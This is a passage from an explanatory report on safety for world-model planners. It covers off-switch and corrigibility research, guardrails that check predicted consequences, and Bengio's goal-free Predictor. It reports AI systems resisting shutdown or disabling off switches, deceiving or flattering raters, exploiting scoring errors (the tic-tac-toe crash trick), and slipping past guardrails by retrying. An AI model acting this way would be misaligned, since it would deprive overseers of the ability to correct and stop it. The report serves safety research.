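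LeCun's planner can represent uncertainty about what will happen, but not about how to score it. A nurse who stops the cart may still provide useful information, for example if she has seen a wet floor that its camera missed. But if she stops it because its objective is wrong, nothing in the planner allows the stop to change how outcomes are scored, so under the existing objective the stop is only an obstacle to the delivery.

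As a remedy, Russell proposes making the system uncertain about its objective. Engineers could hardwire an instruction to serve people's preferences and let the system learn what those preferences are. This would reconcile LeCun's two positions, because the instruction would be immutable but the system's estimate of the preferences could still be corrected. However, that estimate would again be a learned score that has to generalise to unfamiliar cases.

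### Limits of the off-switch result

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The incentive weakens as the robot becomes confident about what people want. If it can learn about their preferences in other ways, it might disable its off switch first and gather the evidence afterwards.

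The original model also assumes that the person knows everything relevant, which is unlikely when an AI has more sensors and computes faster than the person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption and found that an AI with the same goals as a perfectly rational person may still serve those goals best by acting without giving the person a chance to switch it off.

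In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The AI has obtained a program for the job and knows whether it is old or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

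If the AI always asks, the person cannot tell which code they are approving. They refuse on version 1.0, where the average value is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

The AI could defer every time if it could tell the person everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information or allowing limited communication sometimes made the AI defer less. This matters for a planner that reasons in latent states, because it can give people only a partial translation of what it knows.

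Garber and colleagues list other assumptions that earlier researchers had questioned, including that giving feedback places no burden on the person and that the game lasts only one round. The most demanding assumption is that the robot already tries to do what the person wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls this "a difficult open problem" and proposes a method that turns any goal into one under which the system accepts updates.

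### Writing correctability into the objective

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015, and Thorstad lists their four conditions for it. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

Soares and colleagues tried to meet these conditions by making a system indifferent to its switch. If the cart expects to earn 0.95 by carrying on, its designers could credit it with 0.95 when someone stops it, so that it has no reason to lock the cover. But it would also have no reason to repair a broken switch, and a very small advantage could make it prefer either being stopped or carrying on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it better for a robot to learn from being stopped, because this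 gives it a positive reason to keep the switch working.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach, with separate scores for deference, a working off switch and the task. The agent gets +1 for waiting for a person's decision and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. Another score is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the framework does not require uncertainty about preferences and is lexicographic, meaning that a less important score matters only when the more important ones are tied. Delivering more medicine therefore could not make up for a disabled switch.

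This would fit LeCun's architecture well, because engineers could hard-wire these scores into an immutable objective that protects people's ability to make corrections. But an agent that must wait for approval of every action is slow. The planner would also use a predicted latent state to estimate whether the switch works, so it might find situations that the score misjudges. Even a working switch doesn't help if it is on a cart that has gone where nobody can reach it. And even if everything works, the paper proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a correctable system may still do more harm than good.

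Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 by training agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often and to collect as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, because such an agent chooses the short game half the time no matter how many coins the longer one offers.

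The idea would also require changing LeCun's cost module. Clark points out that Thornley's agents have deliberately incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor consider both equally good. LeCun's cost module gives every state a single number, so for any two states, either one has a lower cost or their costs are equal.

### Narrow tasks and short horizons

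LeCun's best reply to Russell is his first, that the robot no longer has a reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. A finite task gives the robot a reason to avoid being stopped only until it is done, and that reason is weak if interruption is unlikely. The cart with a 5% chance of being stopped would give up at most 5% of the value of its delivery to avoid that risk. But the reply does not apply to the drives in the intrinsic cost. In LeCun's 2022 paper, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise that cost over the long run, and a battery keeps running down after every delivery, so this goal does not end with the task.

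A system also has more reason to avoid shutdown the more it values future rewards. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, and values each step at γ times the one before, will value an endless future at 1/(1 − γ). That is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 100 if γ is 0.99. If escaping a permanent shutdown means giving up 5 units of reward, it is worthwhile only in the second case. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar similarly proved that agents may often avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations, but only if they discount the future very little. Thorstad criticises another of their assumptions, that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, on the grounds that modern systems generalise from familiar cases to similar ones.

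A cart whose planner looks only ten seconds ahead cannot plan to copy itself or take over a power supply, but it can still swerve away from a nurse who is reaching for its switch. Limiting the cart's actions helps prevent this. If nothing the cart can do affects whether someone stops it, for instance because staff can cut its power by radio anywhere in the building, the possibility of being stopped lowers every plan's score by the same amount, and resisting would not improve the score.

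The critic complicates this because it is meant to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon. It could teach a system to avoid its off switch, depending on what the memory records. If recording stops at shutdown, the critic never learns what follows. If the robot restarts with an empty battery and the memory links this to the moment before shutdown, the critic will learn to assign a high cost to people approaching the switch. Engineers could prevent this by leaving such episodes out of the critic's training data.

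Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, accepts that narrow planners are safe. He describes a program that won a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's software crashed. Its objective was only to win, but it could do no harm outside the game, and its programmers could fix each trick as they found it. He argues that this works because the setting is restricted, and that it would stop working for a planner that pursues long-term goals in the real world and can foresee the fix.

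Byrnes names AMI Labs among the organisations he thinks are taking this dangerous approach. Language models worry him less because they still choose their words mostly by imitating people, though he thinks reinforcement learning makes them somewhat more ruthless. LeCun holds the opposite view, that planners with explicit objectives would be easier to control than language models. Byrnes considers penalising unfamiliar plans, which would limit how far a planner could exploit errors in its score. But he expects developers to relax the penalty, because they build planners to find new solutions.

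The same pressure applies to the planning horizon. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* describes limiting a system's power, limiting the length of its plans and checking those plans carefully as safety measures, and predicts that they will have greater drawbacks as systems become more capable. AMI wants hierarchical planning and persistent memory, both of which would let a system pursue goals over much longer periods. Some of its intended uses already involve such periods. Controlling a chemical plant, for example, is a single task with no end point.

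## Do guardrails based on predicted consequences make agents safer in tests?

LeCun's guardrail objectives are one example of safeguards that check an action's predicted consequences before the agent acts. Since 2025, researchers have tested such safeguards on robots and LLM agents. LeCun wants to build the guardrail into the planner, but in most of these tests it is a separate component added to an existing agent. Yoshua Bengio has also proposed a separate guardrail, one with no goals of its own.

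### Checking an action before it happens

The designs share the same basic steps. The agent proposes an action, a model predicts its consequences, and a program checks them against a set of safety rules. The program then allows the action, sends it back for revision or blocks it.

Older guardrails judge an action only by the current situation, so they can miss harm that comes later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a project to run by changing the computer's main version of the programming language Python. The change looks harmless, but it breaks other programs that need the old version. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

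Control engineers have a more exact version of this design, called a safety filter, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, adapted to LLM agents. Designers first define a failure set, the states that must never occur, such as a collision. A margin function ℓ(*s*) measures how far a state is from the failure set and is negative inside it. The safety value of a state is

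V(*s*₀) = max over policies π of [ min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ].

V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter allows the agent's next action if it keeps V at zero or above. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy that aims only to avoid failure.

The hospital cart needs 4 metres to stop, and the bed is 5 metres ahead. The margin is 5 metres, but V is 1 because the cart would stop 1 metre from the bed if it braked immediately. After another second without braking, V would be −1, so the filter has to brake now.

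The fallback policy matters because refusing to act is not always safe. A chatbot that refuses to answer does no further harm, but a car keeps moving when its controller stops responding.

### Safety filters in simulations and on robots

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard, a language model with a billion parameters, to act as both the monitor and the fallback policy. It learned from the outcomes of simulated episodes, so it estimates the safety value directly instead of predicting each later state. In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of trials, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a filter given the exact position of everything. In a shopping task with a $50 budget, ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the model ReGuard was trained from.

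The driving tests also showed why the monitor has to look far enough ahead. A monitor trained to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash often detected danger too late, and adding a good fallback policy hardly helped. ReGuard intervened early enough to do better, but it overestimated how well its fallback policy could recover, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which that policy failed to recover.

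Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, moved the safety filter into the latent space of a world model. A classifier learns which latent states count as failures, and the filter estimates the safety value from the world model's predictions. The filter can therefore guard against failures that are hard to describe in equations. The team used it to keep a real robot arm from spilling a bag's contents or knocking over cluttered objects. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new failure with an image while the robot is running. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applied a camera-based filter to obstacle avoidance on a real humanoid robot.

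A safety filter trained with a world model also inherits the model's errors. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data in which the robot never entered the failure region. When the model simulated the robot entering that region, it predicted that the robot would suddenly jump back to safety. A filter that relied on this prediction would treat a dangerous action as harmless, so the researchers made the filter account for the model's uncertainty.

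### Guardrails for LLM agents

SafePred uses an LLM as its world model. For each proposed action, the LLM describes how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, then lists any safety policies it predicts the agent will violate. If the resulting risk score is too high, SafePred explains the problem to the agent and has it revise both the action and the overall plan.

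Chen and colleagues tested a guardrail based on predicted consequences on an agent that used GPT-4o to operate a computer. OS-Harm tests for an agent's own mistakes and for attacks, while WASP tests for attacks hidden in web pages. The HarmonyGuard guardrail judges only the current situation.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed task |
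|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The evidence is weaker for delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict consequences. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already followed the policies 93.2% of the time without a guardrail, and SafePred raised the rate to 100%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which would make the improvement three tasks. A general safety prompt also achieved 100%, but the agent then completed only 2.3% of these tasks. SafePred's clearer advantage is that it helps the agent find a safe way to continue.

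DreamGuard is closer to LeCun's design because it predicts latent states instead of text. A small recurrent network summarises what the agent has done so far and predicts the latent state after the next action. DreamGuard uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has built up over several steps. It blocks an action when the immediate danger is high and pauses the agent when the combined evidence is strong enough. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds.

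On SafetyDrift, a test of gradually increasing risk, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. SafetyDrift also supplied DreamGuard's training data. On three other benchmarks, DreamGuard detected 74% to 77% of unsafe cases and raised false alarms in 10% to 29% of safe ones. When it guarded a live agent running on GPT-5.1, its safety rate was 72.9%, the highest of the guardrails tested.

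DreamGuard's predictions contributed to these results. When Lin and colleagues removed the prediction of the next state, false alarms on one benchmark rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while detection stayed about the same. But the system also needed additional training on examples of risk. When it only learned to predict, it intervened before the first hazard in 9.8% of unsafe cases, compared with 34.8% when it had both kinds of training.

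The same paper tested SafePred, which detected only 15% to 38% of unsafe cases across the four benchmarks and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. The low detection rates suggest that SafePred's near-perfect original scores may not carry over to other tasks, though the results are not directly comparable because the original tests measured how an agent behaved after receiving SafePred's advice.

### When better foresight did not mean more safety

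Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how predicted consequences affect an agent's decisions in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four LLM agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no separate predictor. In the second, it could consult a predictor but could ignore its predictions. In the third, a gate blocked any proposed action whose predicted risk was too high, and the agent had to propose another. The predictor was normally the same LLM as the agent.

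The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, which scores agents from 0 to 100 on how well they keep to limits on tools, data and information flow. The household tasks came from IS-Bench, for which the table gives the percentage of runs confirmed to be both successful and safe.

| Agent | Digital: no predictor | Digital: optional | Digital: enforced | Household: no predictor | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
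|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Enforcement raised the digital safety score for all four agents. Optional advice lowered it for two of them, including Qwen. Qwen's decline is probably not due to chance, because its score also fell by about five or six points when the team used Gemini or DeepSeek as the predictor. On digital tasks, agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

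The household results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe success was 5.5 percentage points lower with the optional predictor available than without it, even though the model never consulted it. The predictions cannot have caused this difference, so other differences of a few points may also be noise. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points under enforcement is more convincing.

Enforcement also doubled the share of GPT-5.6-Terra's attempted household actions that failed, from 6.1% to 12.7%. The measure counts actions that the simulator could not carry out, for instance because a necessary condition was missing, so most of these failures were not accidents. An agent that has to replace a blocked action may suggest something impossible.

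Enforcement also lowered GLM's completion score on digital tasks from 85.7 to 77.3. Average token use rose 6.3-fold on digital tasks and 3.2-fold on household tasks, because the gate needed a new prediction for every revised action.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors separately on recorded tasks. Several missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the current action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 90% accurate but misses every risk. But the predictors also had to guess what the agent would do next, so some of the misses may come from wrong guesses about the agent's actions rather than their consequences.

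### Corrupted and corrected predictions

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the explanations in the gate's feedback with irrelevant text. Qwen's digital safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The same change made Gemini less safe. The results suggest that Qwen did not need a meaningful explanation to behave more safely. The prediction may still have helped, because the gate still used the original risk judgement to decide what to block.

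Only one of the five kinds of damage reversed the risk judgement. With the judgement reversed, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7, and Gemini reached a perfect safety score with a completion score of 4.7. Most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate probably blocks most of them, and the agent breaks few rules because it does very little.

The team also replaced the predictions with real results by trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's score of 84.7 was almost the same as with predictions. Better information about the next step can therefore help some agents a lot. Both agents still committed violations, since an action can be safe when taken and still lead to trouble later.

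### Where a wrong prediction becomes an unsafe act

In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the first attempt and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor identified the danger but rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, partly because pouring was central to the task. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

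The predictor had information about the hazard, so a more accurate forecast might not have prevented this failure. Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey of world-model safety divides the path from observation to action into six stages, which help to locate such errors.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | The data omit a danger | A robot's training data never show it entering the failure region |
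| State and memory | The system loses information about a hazard | The cart forgets a trolley behind a pillar |
| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts the wrong outcome | An imagined robot jumps out of danger |
| Evaluation and planning | The system recognises a danger but scores it too low | The gate permits pouring beside a live power strip |
| Action and control | A correction is late or impossible | The power strip cannot be switched off |
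| Feedback and update | The system learns the wrong lesson | It records a lucky escape as a safe action |

A prediction error need not cause harm. The cart can misjudge the colour of a wall without changing its route. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes something relevant to safety, such as which plans are allowed or which plan looks safest. A small error in the position of a bed may matter more than a large error in the rest of the image.

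The studies of SafePred, DreamGuard and Zhao's guardrails provide evidence about a model's behaviour in tests, which is different from evidence about its predictions, its plans or its long-term operation. The studies don't cover months of use in which the software, users and surroundings change.

### What carries over to JEPA planners

Some of the problems Zhao and colleagues found should not affect a JEPA planner. An LLM agent can ignore or misread a warning, whereas a planner adds the guardrail cost to its score automatically. The planner also specifies the whole sequence of actions, so its world model doesn't need to predict what the agent will do next. A soft penalty might still allow an exception for the kettle because pouring was part of the task, but a hard limit would not.

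These guardrails can still miss hazards or predict consequences wrongly. Even an LLM agent can get past a faulty guardrail by trying again. If the guardrail wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Model exploitation is a greater risk for a planner because it may compare hundreds of plans before it acts.

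*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested whether a JEPA planner's latent state contains the information a safety filter needs. The planner steered a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the world model had learned only to predict movement, without safety labels. The test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

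One test compared three filters, each adjusted to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. One filter used the planner's latent state, one used a latent state also trained to predict safety, and one used its own encoder trained only on safety labels.

| What the filter reads | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| Latent state trained for prediction and safety | 10% | 32% | 32% |
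| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two filters also prevented most collisions, but only by stopping the ball far too often. In this test, a guardrail could not respond to a visible hazard because the latent state omitted the hazard. The test covers only one maze and one world model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

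*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) builds the safety check into planning. The researchers used LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles, with 96 trials in each of three settings. One version of the planner estimated the distance to obstacles from predicted latent states and added a large penalty to plans that seemed to cause a collision. This is close to the soft form of LeCun's guardrail objective.

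The full JEPA-Shield system instead translates the predicted latent states into physical movements and adds a margin for prediction error. The margin was set to cover the difference between predicted and actual movements in about 95% of 1,000 recorded trajectories. The planner then keeps only as much of a plan as the vehicle can follow and still stop safely, wherever it is within that margin.

| Setting | Penalty: parked | Penalty: unsafe | JEPA-Shield: parked | JEPA-Shield: unsafe |
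|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car in a photorealistic scene | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

The two systems differ in more than their safety rules, but a further test isolated the shield's effect by removing it from an otherwise identical planner, which was then unsafe in 34.4% of the tractor-and-trailer trials. When the planner kept the shield but not the error margin, some episodes were also unsafe in two of the settings. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) follows a similar approach, using LeWorldModel to plan within safety limits and calibrating the error margins.

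These are the best results so far for LeCun's idea of planning within guardrails, but the shield also needs physical measurements for training, a calibrated error margin and a reliable way to stop, which a world model and a guardrail objective do not provide. Zero violations in 288 trials is also compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%, if the trials are independent.

The mathematical guarantee covers errors in predicted movement but not a failure to detect an obstacle, and the system assumes that obstacles stay still. The guarantee also assumes that the system's plans resemble those used to set the margin. The team calibrated the margin on recorded driving, but the planner searches for new plans and may favour ones with unusually large errors. A hospital cart would face both problems, because people move and every delivery requires new plans.

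## Is it safer to build the world model and leave goals out of it?

Yoshua Bengio thinks developers should train a powerful world model only to predict, so that it has no aims of its own. In February 2026 LeCun objected that no system is useful without an objective. Bengio answered that he opposes hidden goals, not explicit ones.

LeCun's objection follows from his idea of planning, which he also sets out in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*. Without a task objective to score predicted outcomes, a system would have no basis for choosing between plans.

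LeCun and Bengio both accept goals that people have written down, but they disagree about whether writing them down is enough. LeCun told TIME in 2023 that researchers such as Bengio could not imagine how to make AI systems safe, and offered hard-wired objectives as his solution. Bengio worries about the goals that systems acquire in training without anyone writing them.

### Where hidden goals could come from

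In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces hidden goals to the two stages of language model training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting checkable answers right, completing tasks with tools, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Pleasing raters is a vague goal, and a model can achieve it by flattering or deceiving them. Because of instrumental convergence, a model trained this way may also act to keep itself running, even though nobody asked it to.

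LeCun said the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed poor containment. Bengio writes that agents in the year's incidents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Better containment and explicit limits would solve most of the problem if LeCun is right, but on Bengio's account a system's written objective may be a poor guide to what it will do.

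LeCun's planner avoids some of these sources of hidden goals because its world model is trained to predict video, not to imitate writers or win approval. A policy trained on the planner's own plans might still acquire hidden goals.

### Intelligence without the rest of an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative called Scientist AI. They divide agency into three ingredients. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and reason with knowledge, affordances are the actions a system can take, and goal-directedness is the tendency to use them for some end. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Bengio and his co-authors argue that agency is dangerous only when all three ingredients are present.

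Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent without having goals. It has few ways to act on the world because it only returns probabilities. If training succeeded perfectly, each question would have only one correct output, and the system could not choose a different answer because of the effects it would have.

The 2025 proposal counts planning as part of intelligence, and defines planning as reasoning about which sequence of actions is most likely to succeed. Scientist AI could therefore work out how a thief would get into a hospital pharmacy without having the goal of getting in. The answer would help the hospital's security staff, but it would also help a thief who asked for it.

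The proposal rules out goals that persist from one question to the next. It also makes the system stateless, so each answer depends only on the current question and its context. The system keeps general knowledge in its weights but no record of the questions it has answered. Of the kinds of persistent memory LeCun asks for, it would have factual memory but no episodic memory of its own use.

A stateless system would find it harder to carry out a strategy that depends on remembering its progress. But it could still have a hidden goal, because a bias in the weights would affect every answer even if the system could not remember earlier ones. So the proposal also needs a way to train the weights without creating such a bias.

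### Separating claims from facts

Bengio and LeCun use the term "world model" differently. LeCun's world model predicts latent states. In Bengio's 2025 proposal, the world model produces causal theories that explain a set of observations, and a second component, the inference machine, uses these theories to answer questions. These can include questions about what an action would cause, so together the two components can do what LeCun's world model does, but they work with statements that people can read.

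*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the design in more detail. Most of the work comes from LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched to put safety ahead of commercial interests (*Introducing LawZero*).

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved statements count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, an article saying that the Earth is flat is recorded as the fact that its author wrote this. Text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", becomes a statement that can be true or false, such as "Yoshua said 'Hello!'"

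The system also has to estimate whether each claim is true. Suppose the hospital's lift is out of order 10% of the time. A porter says it is broken on 90% of the days when it is, and on 5% of the days when it isn't. After hearing the porter, the probability that the lift is broken is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

If a porter tells ten visitors that the lift is broken and they repeat it, their statements should hardly change the probability that it is broken, because the porter's statement already explains theirs. A model trained to imitate people might learn only that everyone says the lift is broken.

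The component that makes these estimates is called the Predictor. If D is the training data, *x* the context and *y* a statement, the Predictor returns

Q(*y* | *x*) ≈ P₀(*y* | *x*, D).

P₀ contains the probabilities assumed before seeing any data, and it favours simpler explanations. The right-hand side is the posterior, the probability that follows from P₀ and the data by the rules of probability. The researchers call a Predictor honest if it aims only at the posterior. It can still be wrong when the data are poor or the computer has too little time.

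For hard questions, a second network called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and combines the results. People can read these statements more easily than they can inspect a latent state. However, the network might hold information that the statements leave out, and the paper says its method only partly solves this problem.

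### Training that ignores the effects of answers

A forecast can change what it predicts. If a respected forecaster says a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true might learn to make events more predictable instead of predicting them better.

The 2026 paper illustrates this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The Predictor outputs the probability of a step to the right, and any figure it outputs between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker towards 10 using only accurate forecasts, by outputting 75% when the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% when it is to the right.

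To rule this out, the paper requires training to be consequence-invariant, which roughly means that it must treat two futures alike if nothing in the past or in the initial assumptions distinguishes them. On the number line, where left and right are mirror images, a Predictor that respects this symmetry has to match any pull towards 10 with an equal pull towards −10, so it cannot steer towards 10 alone. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The researchers prove that the ideal posterior respects such symmetries. They do not expect a partly trained network to do so exactly, and require only that training treat the alternatives equally.

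Developers could not use reinforcement learning to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers, or keep the version whose answers users liked best. The Predictor must learn from a fixed dataset, but developers could record the effects of its answers and add these records to the data for a later Predictor.

A JEPA trained on recorded video would meet part of this requirement, because its training does not reward it for changing what happens in the video. AdaJEPA would not, because it adjusts its weights based on the results of its own actions. LeCun wants systems that keep learning while they work, but the safety argument for the Predictor does not cover that kind of learning.

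### The scaffold and the guardrail

An ordinary computer program, called the scaffold, controls which questions go to the Predictor and how the answers are used. Any goals belong in this program, where people can read and audit them.

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it gives the answer and if it withholds it. If *p* is the first probability and *p*₀ the second, the guardrail blocks the answer when

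ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α.

The left-hand side is the increase in the log-odds of harm. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds increase by 0.70, and a guardrail with α set to 0.5 would block the answer.

Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass this guardrail, but if their effects add, together they would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 36%. The researchers therefore require a separate limit on the total increase. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which is not true of every system.

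The same guardrail could check the actions of other systems. In the 2026 conference talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes using non-agentic models to monitor untrusted AI agents. According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, or the agent may find a way around it.

### What the safety bound says

The 2026 paper's main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem says that at every stage of training

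probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If a huge number of untrained, randomly generated Predictors were sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the posterior, R would be the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors in any group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no reassurance.

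The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The paper's case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot can gradually harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

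That figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But mistakes by one network often have a common cause. A Predictor that misunderstood a single form of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of such Predictors might be close to 1%. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors may be much less rare if the relevant mistakes barely affect the training score.

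The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could refute an estimate by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove that they are rare.

Several other conditions have to hold:

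- The initial assumptions and the data must be neutral, so nobody may have chosen them to steer the Predictor's answers towards some outcome.
- Training must include enough questions about the harm in question.
- People have to specify that harm. The researchers say that a definition able to withstand a determined optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.
- The posterior itself must lead to safe decisions. The theorem measures risk by what one could conclude from the data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal can still hurt someone.

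The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, attacks on the system, interactions between several Predictors, or unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power. For the hospital cart, these errors may be the greater danger, because a Predictor with no goal of causing harm can still fail to detect a patient.

No one has shown that the full training recipe works, either. The paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve, but not how to build it, and leaves experiments to future work. LeCun's case for controllability by construction also relies on untested learned components.

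### Building an agent from the Predictor

Most developers want systems that act, and a system that only answers questions may lose to one that acts on its own. A commenter on podcast host Robert Wiblin's 2026 interview with Bengio compares an army whose machine advises soldiers where to aim with one whose machine fires by itself. A business advised by AI might be at a similar disadvantage against one run entirely by AI.

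The Predictor is easy to turn into an agent. The 2025 proposal describes a user who asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. For the hospital cart, a short program could take the user's place. The program would supply the goal and the memory, and the Predictor would supply the predictions. This is close to LeCun's planner, with statements in place of latent states.

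Bengio now wants to build such an agent. He told Wiblin in April 2026 that an honest Predictor could estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The system could then choose actions by comparing these estimates. He also plans to modify the training so that the agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. He had not yet published the mathematics, and the July paper covers only the Predictor, leaving agents for later.

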